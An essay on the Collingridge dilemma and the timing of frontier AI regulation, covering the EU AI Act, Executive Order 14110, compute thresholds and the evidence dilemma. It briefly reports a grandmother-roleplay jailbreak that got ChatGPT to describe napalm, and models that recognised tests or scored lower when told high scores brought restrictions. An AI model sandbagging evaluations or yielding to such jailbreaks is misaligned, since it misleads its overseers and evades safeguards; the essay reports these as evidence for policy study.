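# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of frontier AI regulation

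## The dilemma and the turn to frontier AI rules, 2021 to 2023

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a new technology. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm the technology will do. Once the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, working mainly from nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car. Writers on technology policy have cited him ever since, and AI is a new example of the problem. Between 2021 and 2023, the European Union and the United States began to write rules for the most capable AI models, mostly before any such model had caused the kind of disaster that officials feared.

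### The information problem and the power problem

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote the central passage of Collingridge's book, from page 19. In a technology's early stages, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

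That sentence joins two difficulties. The information problem is that nobody can foresee the effects of a young technology well enough to justify or design controls. The power problem is that by the time anyone can, investment, habits, linked technologies and political interests have grown up around the technology and make it hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives a reason why the two problems so often occur together. The benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete and immediate and go to particular firms and buyers, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. The people who benefit therefore have a reason to defend the technology before the people it harms are aware of the harm.

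Collingridge's own example was the motor car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his argument that changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later, those effects were obvious, but change was hard.

Parliament's debates that year partly support Collingridge. According to Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, one member asked the government on 20 July to refuse registration to any car able to exceed twenty miles an hour. Another wanted to keep any car able to exceed fifteen off the public highway. They complained of speed, dust and damage to road surfaces, and nobody in the exchange mentioned exhaust. The minister, John Burns, would not require a mechanical limit on speed, though he had agreed to most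 of the sixty-nine requests from local authorities for lower speed limits. A third member, who wanted all the roads tarred, already assumed that getting rid of cars was impossible.

The case does not fit the dilemma neatly. Politicians in 1908 saw harms and acted on them, but these were not the harms that mattered most by 1980, and some entrenchment had already set in. A strict speed limit would have been an early rule to control dust, and any effect on air pollution would have been accidental.

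Croy objects to the dilemma on similar grounds, arguing that most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor fully set, and that prediction improves by degrees. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also rejects the extreme reading, because industrial countries have brought many environmental and safety risks under control. They did well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with a new factory that emits a known pollutant. They had more trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well. Collingridge himself did not think the position was hopeless. He favored corrigible decisions, whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply.

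### The pacing problem and the precautionary principle

People often substitute one of two related ideas for the dilemma, which changes the question. One is the pacing problem, the complaint that law moves more slowly than technology. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes legislatures in gridlock and courts moving at a glacial pace while technologies speed up. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others get no real oversight.

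Adam Thierer, a technology-policy writer then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued in 2018 that the dilemma is in a sense just the pacing problem restated, with more stress on social forces and an implied remedy of controlling technologies while they are still young. The two ideas do overlap, because slow law gives a technology more time to entrench itself. But if a parliament could pass any law overnight, which would remove the pacing problem, its members would still not know what to put in the law. If they waited until they did know, they would still have to win the vote against everyone who had come to depend on the technology. Thierer's version leaves out this ignorance, which is half of the dilemma and the reason early control might go wrong. The dilemma also does not imply his remedy, because the information problem is as much an argument against early control as the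 power problem is an argument for it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) keeps the two ideas apart and treats slow law as something that makes the dilemma worse, which seems the better account.

The precautionary principle also differs from the dilemma because it is a guide to what a government should do about the predicament, and its versions vary widely in strength. The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) contains a strong one. Anyone who proposes an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must show that the expected benefits outweigh the damage, and where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Applied to AI, that wording would stop every frontier release, because developers do not fully understand what their models can do even after long testing.

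Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong precautionary principle as paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it, partly because putting the burden of proof on firms makes them research the risks of what they sell. That is a good reason to make firms produce evidence. For a technology whose effects nobody can yet foresee, the harder question is how much evidence should be enough.

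The version in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) requires much less. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a valid reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This removes one argument for delay but doesn't specify which measures to take. Much of the information problem also remains, since a government that cannot foresee a harm will struggle to judge which measures against it are cost-effective.

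### Frontier models, and rules before or after harm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and one that may have dangerous abilities nobody has found yet. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The term entered the policy debate in July 2023 with the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who both worked on the white paper, list the dangerous abilities they had in mind in an essay also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, including helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, exploiting flaws in critical software and evading human control.

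They also give an example of an ability that stayed hidden. Researchers had had wide access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to "think step by step" improved its answers. That trick was harmless, but a dangerous ability could go unnoticed in the same way.

Lawmakers cannot write a rule for abilities that nobody has listed, so they chose something they could measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a rule applies. The American threshold of 2023 was 10^26 operations, and the European one was a tenth of that, 10^25. Anderljung and Korinek support such thresholds as a first step but concede that computation is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

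Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. This matters for the power problem because nobody can recall those copies, whatever a later law requires.

A government that wants to reduce harm from these models can act before the harm or after it. An *ex ante* rule, made in advance, requires a developer to take precautions whether or not anything has gone wrong, such as testing the model, reporting the results, and not releasing it without safeguards. Liability applies *ex post*, after someone is injured. The injured person sues, and a court decides who caused the injury and whether that party is legally responsible and must pay damages. The prospect of paying damages gives firms a reason to take care beforehand, without anyone having to specify in advance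 what care consists of.

Liability seems to avoid the information problem posed by a poorly understood technology, because courts judge harms that have already happened. But the threat of damages only deters a firm that expects victims to trace the harm back to it and has the money to pay, and no company could compensate the world for a pandemic. Anderljung and Korinek point out that many harmful uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and criminal impersonation, were already illegal in 2023. They thought that holding developers liable for reckless releases would probably need new legislation.

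### From the first EU draft to the December 2023 agreement

Some measures from these years gave the state information, some restricted developers or users, and some recorded promises that nobody could enforce. People debating the timing of regulation often treat all three kinds as the same.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Commission called the proposal the first legal framework on AI anywhere and said the rules would apply where the safety and fundamental rights of EU citizens were at stake. The proposal would restrict AI mainly according to its use, banning a few practices and imposing duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

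In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in under two months. The launch changed what legislators thought they were regulating. An Associated Press story carried by AZERTAC, the Azerbaijani state news agency, described European officials scrambling to update their 2021 draft. A legal notice, *AI Act: Political Agreement Reached*, dates the main revision to 14 June 2023 and attributes it to the growing use of generative AI.

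In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but no government did.

In July 2023 the Biden administration invited the leaders of seven AI companies to the White House, where they committed to a set of safety practices. The commitments were voluntary, so the companies were not legally bound to keep them.

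Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of models above the American compute threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government. This reporting duty is a visibility measure, which gives the state information about models without restricting them.

A few days later the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight governments, including those of China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was also a promise, but it committed its signatories to less than the companies had promised in July, since it mostly recorded agreement that a problem existed.

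The AI Act negotiators reached a deal in the second week of December, after disagreeing over general-purpose models. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but that the European Parliament's stricter approach seemed to have prevailed. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" would have to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, and assess and reduce their risks. Lokmat Times' *European Council and Parliament strike deal on first rules for AI* lists the rules for such models first among the changes since 2021. The agreement would therefore both produce information about these models and restrict them. Fines ran up to 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

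The EU's AI Act was not yet law, and the European Parliament did not adopt the text until 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46. Meanwhile, the US government was learning more about frontier models but gaining little power over them. Anderljung and Korinek observed in January 2024 that if the Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do to stop it.

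### Too early, too late or aimed at the wrong thing

Critics have faulted this record as both too early and too late. *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay prompted by SB 1047, a later Californian bill on frontier models, calls that bill premature and argues for waiting until the potential for catastrophe is more clearly demonstrated. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* argues that the political opening in the period as a whole came before most of the truly harmful abilities had appeared, and that it invited laws about technologies that did not yet exist. The argument that governments moved too late is that ChatGPT had already been in mass use for months by the time of the first White House commitments.

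Others think the timing of regulation matters less than what it targets. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that the AI Act's drafters repeatedly targeted the technical approach of the day, and developers then moved on to another. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If they are right, a compute threshold could have been introduced at the right time and still have covered the wrong things.

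Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the steps of 2021 to 2023 were too early, too late or aimed at the wrong thing, or what evidence would distinguish these failures. A year without a catastrophe may mean that the danger was never there or that the safeguards worked, and outsiders can't tell which. The measures also differ too much for a single verdict. An unnecessary reporting duty creates some extra paperwork, while an unnecessary ban can keep a useful product off the market. Each measure can be assessed by its drawbacks, what governments learned from it, how easily they could then change it, and whether the harms that did occur came from the models and companies it covered.

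## Collingridge's own answer: decisions that can be corrected

Collingridge thought the most important thing to know about a measure was how easily people could change it later. Because nobody can reliably make the forecast that an early rule depends on, he asked how to decide without one. Readers often remember him differently. *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Morozov, 2012) describes him as wanting to solve the dilemma "mostly by urging us to exert more control" over technologies. He did want the public to have more say, but he did not conclude that governments must regulate early.

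### Deciding under ignorance

The standard way to make an uncertain choice is to list each option's possible outcomes, give each outcome a probability and a value, and pick the option with the highest expected value. This works for decisions under risk, such as how much fire insurance to buy. Collingridge held that early decisions about a technology are decisions under ignorance, in which nobody can even complete the list of outcomes. An official in 1908 could have estimated the odds of a car hitting a horse, but not the odds of children breathing lead from exhaust, because refiners only began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s.

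Croy traces this position to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can expose errors in their beliefs but can never prove the beliefs right. Collingridge applied this idea to decisions, reasoning that if nobody can show in advance that a decision is right, it makes sense to choose one whose mistakes will be easy to find and repair. He thought a planner could judge how easy that would be from the technology itself, without predicting what would happen to it. Genus and Stirling add a political reason for his view: where officials accept only fully justified decisions as rational, there is strong pressure to hide gaps in knowledge.

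### Four criteria and their price

In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is corrigible if a mistake "can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and does little damage before someone corrects it. Trying out a bus route is a corrigible decision. The city can tell from passenger counts within months whether people want the route, and if they don't, it can send the buses elsewhere. A tramway along the same street would be much harder to undo.

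Controllability extends beyond single errors to the direction of a whole technology. A city may quickly repair a dangerous junction yet have no practical way to make its residents less dependent on cars. Genus and Stirling link controllability to what Collingridge called control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. For the tramway, that includes the cost of digging up the rails. Where nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since abandoning them wastes less money.

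Flexibility means keeping options open. An electricity company that builds many small power stations can stop after the fifth if demand falls, or use a different fuel for the sixth. A company that puts all its money into one large station has neither choice. But small stations lack the economies of scale of a large one, so the first company's flexibility makes its electricity cost more to produce, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

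A choice is insensitive to error if people can find and remedy a mistake quickly and being wrong makes "little difference to the final pay-off". For example, if a power company finishes a small station a year before anyone needs the power, it loses a year's interest on a modest loan. The later idea of resilience is similar. In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens propose it for technologies including AI, because risk analysis and precaution both work poorly when nobody can predict the risks.

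Collingridge admitted that corrigibility, controllability and flexibility were all expensive. Croy's main objection is that deciding how much to spend on monitoring and spare capacity requires predicting how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the sort of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy adds that people in a hurry, such as researchers looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably accept less flexibility. He would require only some of the options a society develops to be corrigible.

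This is a good objection to the claim that people need no foresight at all. It is less effective against the weaker claim that they can often tell which of two options would be easier to abandon, even when they cannot tell whether they will want to abandon it.

### The hedging circle

Collingridge's account of energy planning shows how careful people can end up with an inflexible technology. Planners fear a shortage of electricity more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and order more of the technology they already have, large central power stations. Once the stations are running, electricity is plentiful and consumers use more of it. The forecast then appears to have been right, and the planners order more stations. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Genus and Stirling explain that when planners weigh the consequences of error, they consider only a failure to meet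 the forecast demand, so building more of the same always looks safer than investing in efficiency or smaller local supplies.

American forecasts support part of this story. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* reports that models from the early 1970s drastically overestimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000. The modellers had extended trends from years of cheap oil and missed both the later price shocks and the efficiency measures that followed. The one forecast that came close was meant to show that a future powered by renewables was possible, not to predict what would happen. The forecasts were too high, as Collingridge would have expected, but demand did not rise to meet them, which shows that a price shock can break the circle.

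Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be inflexible: a long lead time, large units, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. A long lead time delays learning from mistakes, and large units make each mistake bigger. Capital and special infrastructure are hard to recover or put to another use. He found these signs in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. All of them promised economies of scale if the original decision was right, but a mistake would be slow and expensive to correct.

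### The criteria applied to AI and to its rules

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it, unless it has also published the weights. But somebody has to notice a mistake first, and researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for months before anyone found the step-by-step prompting trick. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that companies and public bodies keep putting AI into critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise a problem only after it has done significant harm.

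Correction also has to be fast, because even an inexpensive remedy does not help much if harm spreads faster than people can respond. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. The damage could spread across the economy, so regulators might have to step in before it fully appeared, and human checks might not work on that scale.

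The industry behind frontier models also has most of the signs of inflexibility. Training needs huge data centres, specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and companies commit much of the money before they know what the models will be able to do. They also have a motive to over-order, similar to the hedging circle, because a company short of computing power falls behind its rivals, while one with a surplus can look for new ways to sell it. Collingridge thought competition could make a technology harder to redirect, because rivals concentrate on improving one design and stop exploring others.

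Even the software may be hard to change once an organisation depends on it. Collingridge and Margetts studied the computerisation of the British social security system and argued that large government computing projects can meet Collingridge's criteria for inflexible technology. A ministry that rebuilt its casework around an AI model could also find the model hard to change.

A rule for AI is also a decision under ignorance, so the same criteria apply to it. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold at the wrong level need to notice the error and then change the number. It is easier to notice that a rule is too weak than that it is too strict. If an accident follows from a weak rule, there are victims and probably an inquiry, whereas the loss from a strict rule may be a product that nobody built, and the people who would have used it never learn what they missed. Companies will complain about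 a strict rule, but they have a reason to complain whether or not it is a mistake.

Rules can become entrenched, much as technologies do. Companies hire compliance staff, consultants sell audits, and lawmakers reuse the rule's definitions in other laws. A large developer that has already paid to comply may be glad that new rivals must pay too. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) therefore recommends that policymakers treat AI policies as provisional and plan from the start for revision and rollback. It also warns that an early intervention can put a system on a path that is hard to correct with later regulation. For example, a rule that covers only models above a certain size gives developers a reason to seek the same abilities in smaller ones.

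The measures of 2023 differ widely in how easily they can be corrected. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, while most changes to the AI Act need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The executive order therefore has the lower control cost, but a president can cancel a sound rule as easily as a mistaken one. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) names further drawbacks of rules that change quickly, including loopholes, uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the body that regulates them. Frequent revisions also give lobbyists more opportunities to influence the rules.

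### Parson's revision

Collingridge described knowledge of a technology growing over time while control over it declines. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, argued in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that the two vary separately from case to case. Familiar kinds of pollution escape the dilemma because people know enough about them in time. In other cases people know little, but so few organisations have the technology that control remains possible for decades. Parson describes three types of risk that industrial countries have managed fairly well and three that they have found harder to manage.

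| Type of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed fairly well** | | | |
| New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Pollutants from combustion, industrial waste | Good, because the physics and chemistry are familiar | Contested and often late, but it tends to catch up |
| Complex systems with built-in precautions | Civil aviation, electrical grids, nuclear power | Weak, because serious failures are rare and have complicated causes | Strong, with expert operators and several layers of protection |
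| Extreme risks from scientific research | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Very weak, with experts divided on whether the danger was real | Strong, through public funding and small research communities |
| **Harder to manage** | | | |
| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Smog from car exhaust, damage to the ozone layer | Late, and disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use |
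| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and driving, genetic enhancement of children | Weak until people have adapted to the technology | Difficult, because it has to reach the behaviour of many users |
| Weakly defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Weak, because one name covers many different risks | Weak, because rules can easily miss their target |

An old product can still be harmful. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s how chlorine from them destroys ozone. Parson concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

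He qualifies the successes. Pollution controls usually came after the pollution, which is tolerable only if nature does not suffer a sudden or irreversible collapse in the meantime. He allows that the expert assessments of extreme research risks may have been little more than a ritual and that humanity may simply have been lucky.

Parson puts AI among the weakly defined technologies because its name covers a mixture of methods and uses, and debates about "AI" can hide their differences. Rules for such a technology may cover too much or too little, or developers may evade them, as researchers did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. The frontier-model rules of 2023 look like an attempt to avoid this problem by using a numerical threshold to define a small class of models. This may work for training, since few companies can afford to train such models and a government can find them. But millions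 of people then use the models for purposes the developers did not plan, which makes AI in use more like smartphones than civil aviation.

Where serious harm might occur before anyone understood it, Parson would accept stricter controls than might turn out to be necessary, possibly including limits on research, rather than wait. Governments would have to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect those controls as they learned. He would also give expert bodies some power to decide what a rule covers, which he admits moves authority away from democratic institutions. His proposal in effect combines early control with Collingridge's corrigibility, so it depends on whether governments actually revise their rules.

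### Criticisms and replies

One group of critics thinks Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify assumptions in the dilemma about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They compare its outlook to an engineer's when adjusting a machine from outside. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". His answer is fair for entrenchment, in which he always included interests and institutions. But the outside view leaves out researchers and companies, who make choices throughout a technology's development and may be able to change it before any government acts. Liebert and Schmidt also note that he was not very specific about what "early" and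 "late" meant. In AI, a government could be early for one harm and late for another.

Collingridge also had little to say about who should decide. Genus and Stirling find no method in his work for identifying the people a technology affects, or for giving them influence against powerful interests. He came closest when he said that learning by trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". Vetoes would make rash commitments less likely, but his proposal might make the power problem worse, because a group that profits from a mistake could use its veto to prevent the correction.

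The most important objection for frontier AI is that trial and error fails when the first error is a catastrophe. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that humanity learned to cope with danger from repeated disasters, such as epidemics and earthquakes, and that this experience is a poor guide to a disaster that would end human civilisation. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, raise a similar problem for environmental hazards, where some errors affect the whole planet or last for centuries, and others stay hidden for years. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about twenty-five years to accumulate.

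Collingridge's answer was that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. For a technology whose first failure could be catastrophic, that would mean not running the trial at all. Liebert and Schmidt observe that such criteria, taken seriously, could stop the development of new technologies altogether. A government would have to know which first errors would be catastrophic to apply the principle more selectively, and that brings back the information problem.

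Morone and Woodhouse offer a more practical reply. They studied how the United States regulated five kinds of risk, including toxic chemicals and nuclear power, and found a more intelligent process than they had expected. Regulators put protections in place to limit the damage from an error, and sometimes assumed the worst while they were uncertain. They also tested for dangers instead of waiting for accidents to reveal them. Testing an AI model before release takes the same approach, since it lets some failures happen where they do little harm. But it doesn't protect against dangers that the tests miss.

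Small steps can also be too slow. Genus and Stirling mention climate change, which seems to call for urgent, large-scale change. Supporters of incremental decisions can reply that small changes add up, but Genus and Stirling concede that the tension remains.

### Questions to put to a precedent

People arguing about AI often cite an earlier technology as proof that early rules work, or that they don't. Four questions help show how strongly a precedent supports either claim.

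- What did people know at the time? A warning that looks obvious now may have been one of many, most of them wrong.
- How concentrated was control? A rule that worked on a few laboratories with public funding may not work on a product that anyone can copy.
- Could officials revise the rule, and did they? A power to revise that nobody uses leaves the mistake in place.
- What would waiting have cost? The answer includes any harm in the meantime and any loss of control, set against the benefits that an early rule delayed.

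Hindsight distorts the answers, because people who know the outcome tend to judge the decision by it. Morone and Woodhouse consider several explanations other than good regulation for the absence of a disaster: luck, harm that has yet to appear, or a response that happened to suit one danger but offered no lessons for the next. Parson likewise warns that a low death toll does not prove that anyone managed a rare but severe risk well.

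People can also choose cases that suit their side. Someone who favours early rules can cite lead, where, as Genus and Stirling recount, one dominant expert's findings in the 1930s led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. An opponent can cite recombinant DNA, where the feared epidemics never came. Either case may be a good guide to AI, but anyone who cites it needs to show that it resembles AI in what people knew and who held control, not only that its outcome supports their view.

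For the largest risks, history is biased, and choosing different cases cannot fix this. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* points out that nobody can survive an extinction and learn from it. All the precedents come from dangers that humanity survived, so the record would contain no extinction however high the risk had been.

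## The argument for acting before harm was shown

In July 2023, no AI model had caused a disaster. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in their white paper that the models then in public use did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety, but they still wanted governments to start regulating. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A new model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and has not found.
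2. Once the public can use a model, its safeguards will not reliably prevent misuse.
3. Models and the methods behind them spread quickly, and nobody can recall a copy.
4. Governments need years to pass a law and build a regulator, and models improve much faster than that.
5. A government that waits for proof of harm will therefore act too late, so at least some rules must come before the proof.

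There was good evidence in 2023 that safeguards fail. Anderljung and Korinek describe a user who got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. The white paper adds that harm often depends on a context the developer never sees, since the same writing skill can be used for an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

Models had also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 was harder to copy, and outsiders took about two years to reproduce it. Legislation moved slowly. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act almost three years after the Commission proposed it, and ChatGPT was released in between.

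These premises support the conclusion only with two further assumptions. The first is that the harm is too severe to leave to the courts afterwards, and the white paper limits its case to harms of that kind. The second is that a rule will reduce the harm even if lawmakers write it before they understand that harm. The white paper offers much less support for this second assumption, which critics such as Dean Ball dispute, and concedes that anticipating the risks of frontier AI is "far from straightforward".

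### What the white paper proposed and conceded

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. Companies, academics and civil society groups would write safety standards and keep revising them. Developers would register their models and report on them, so that regulators would know what was being developed. Governments would make sure that developers met the standards, through measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences. Anderljung and colleagues thought developers might eventually need a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps even to develop one, but that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

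They conceded that acting too early could "risk ossification", and that regulation could slow safety research, concentrate power in a few licensed companies or give governments a power they might abuse. The plan also assumed that frontier models would stay expensive. If millions of people could train one, governments would have to focus on how people used the models. They also disagreed about how to define "frontier". Most tied the term to dangerous abilities, while some preferred to cover any attempt to push beyond existing models. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gave them inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

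Six months later, Anderljung and Korinek wrote that the burden on developers should fall if AI proved less risky than expected, and that if progress slowed, governments could go back to responding after harm had occurred. Their proposal is close to what Collingridge called a corrigible decision, although they named no date or test that would trigger these changes.

### What anyone could foresee in 2023

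The case depends most on the claim that dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly. If developers could predict them, a government could wait to act until one was expected.

Developers could already predict a language model's *loss* very well. A model learns by guessing the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text, and loss measures how wrong the guesses are. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters, so a company can use small models to estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. But developers can't tell from the loss whether the model will be able to write malware. The white paper reports that some abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, improved quite suddenly as models grew. Researchers call these emergent abilities.

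The computer scientists Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that such jumps were a "mirage" that came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the test gives a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, earns the point with probability *p*^10. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises from about 0.1% to 11%, and if *p* then reaches 0.95, the score reaches 60%. The model improves steadily at each digit, but a chart of its scores looks flat at first and then rises sharply.

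Anderljung and colleagues had two replies. First, people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Second, a forecaster would have to choose the right smooth measure in advance from many options, each of which leads to a different forecast. For example, one measure might count a wrong answer as nearly right because the number is close, and another because the solver's only mistake was to multiply once instead of dividing.

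Both sides may be right. If abilities build up gradually, somebody could in principle track them. But a regulator needs to know when a model will become useful for, say, breaking into a power company's network. In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to tell beforehand whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

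People can also discover new behavior in a model after training, as they did with GPT-3 and the step-by-step prompt, and the argument about measurement does not apply to such discoveries. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Customers can also train a finished model further on their own data, or connect it to a search engine or a program that runs code, so even a perfect forecast of what the model could do alone would not cover what people later built with it.

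Still, this was a milder ignorance than Collingridge had in mind, because the white paper named its main dangers in advance. The unknowns were which would come first and in what year. Forecasters had mostly underestimated future scores on AI tests. Progress has stayed fast since 2024. By late 2025 AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and by December 2026 the best often finished tasks that take a person a day or more.

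### What tests for dangerous abilities can show

If nobody can predict whether a model will have an ability, the alternative is to test for it. In 2023 a tester would pick a dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, and try by every available means to get the model to do it. The white paper describes these methods as bespoke and at an early stage. Success showed that the model had the ability, but failure might only have meant that the tester had asked in the wrong way.

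Some AI companies have acted before harm occurred and without proof that their models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Meanwhile, reassuring test results had become harder to trust, partly because models increasingly distinguished tests from real use. During one test, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model included the possibility that the task might be checking whether it would sabotage its own performance to be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Tests can also miss ordinary failures. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make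 errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed.

Tests in 2026 could therefore give strong evidence that a model was dangerous, but only weak evidence that it was safe. Weak tests let most models through if a regulator has to prove danger, but hold models back if a company has to prove safety. Anderljung and Korinek would put the burden of proof on the company for the riskiest systems, as regulators do with medicines and aircraft, because the industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator.

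The white paper also suggested a compromise for models whose tests found no severe risk but left real doubt. The developer could release such a model under close monitoring, with limits on who could obtain the weights. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared within perhaps twelve months, the regulator could classify the model as safe enough to be free of the extra restrictions. Lack of evidence would then justify a restriction only for a limited time. But a year without incident would reveal little about the chance of a rare disaster, or about the risks from tools that people invent later.

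### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report named this predicament the "evidence dilemma." Governments commissioned the report, a review of the science, after the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition, published in January 2025, warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

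In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a greater danger in acting early. They warn of "entrenching ineffective interventions" and of measures that do harm. This brings the dilemma closer to Collingridge's, except that they worry about a bad rule becoming hard to change, while he worried about the technology. They also stress the harm society may suffer while it waits more than the rising cost of remedies. The 2026 edition does not recommend any policy.

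Its explanation of why evidence is scarce is more useful than the dilemma itself. Some of the missing information is unknown to everyone, such as why a model gives a particular answer. Other information is known only inside the companies, including what data went into a model, how it performed in internal tests and what the most capable unreleased systems can do. Waiting may eventually help with the scientific questions, but it does little to reveal what companies have commercial reasons to keep private. A law could require them to disclose that information within months.

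The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar view in July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* page says that governments need scientific evidence, but by the time it is clear, "it may be too late to act on it". UN News (2026) described a different problem, that the technology may have moved on by the time enough evidence exists. Governments need faster research to keep evidence current, and they need to act earlier when evidence would arrive only after the damage.

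The panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio, who chaired the report, is also one of the panel's two chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his warning that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Science cannot guarantee that for most other powerful technologies either. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to look harder for evidence, but it does not by itself justify any particular restriction.

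### How much evidence a rule needs

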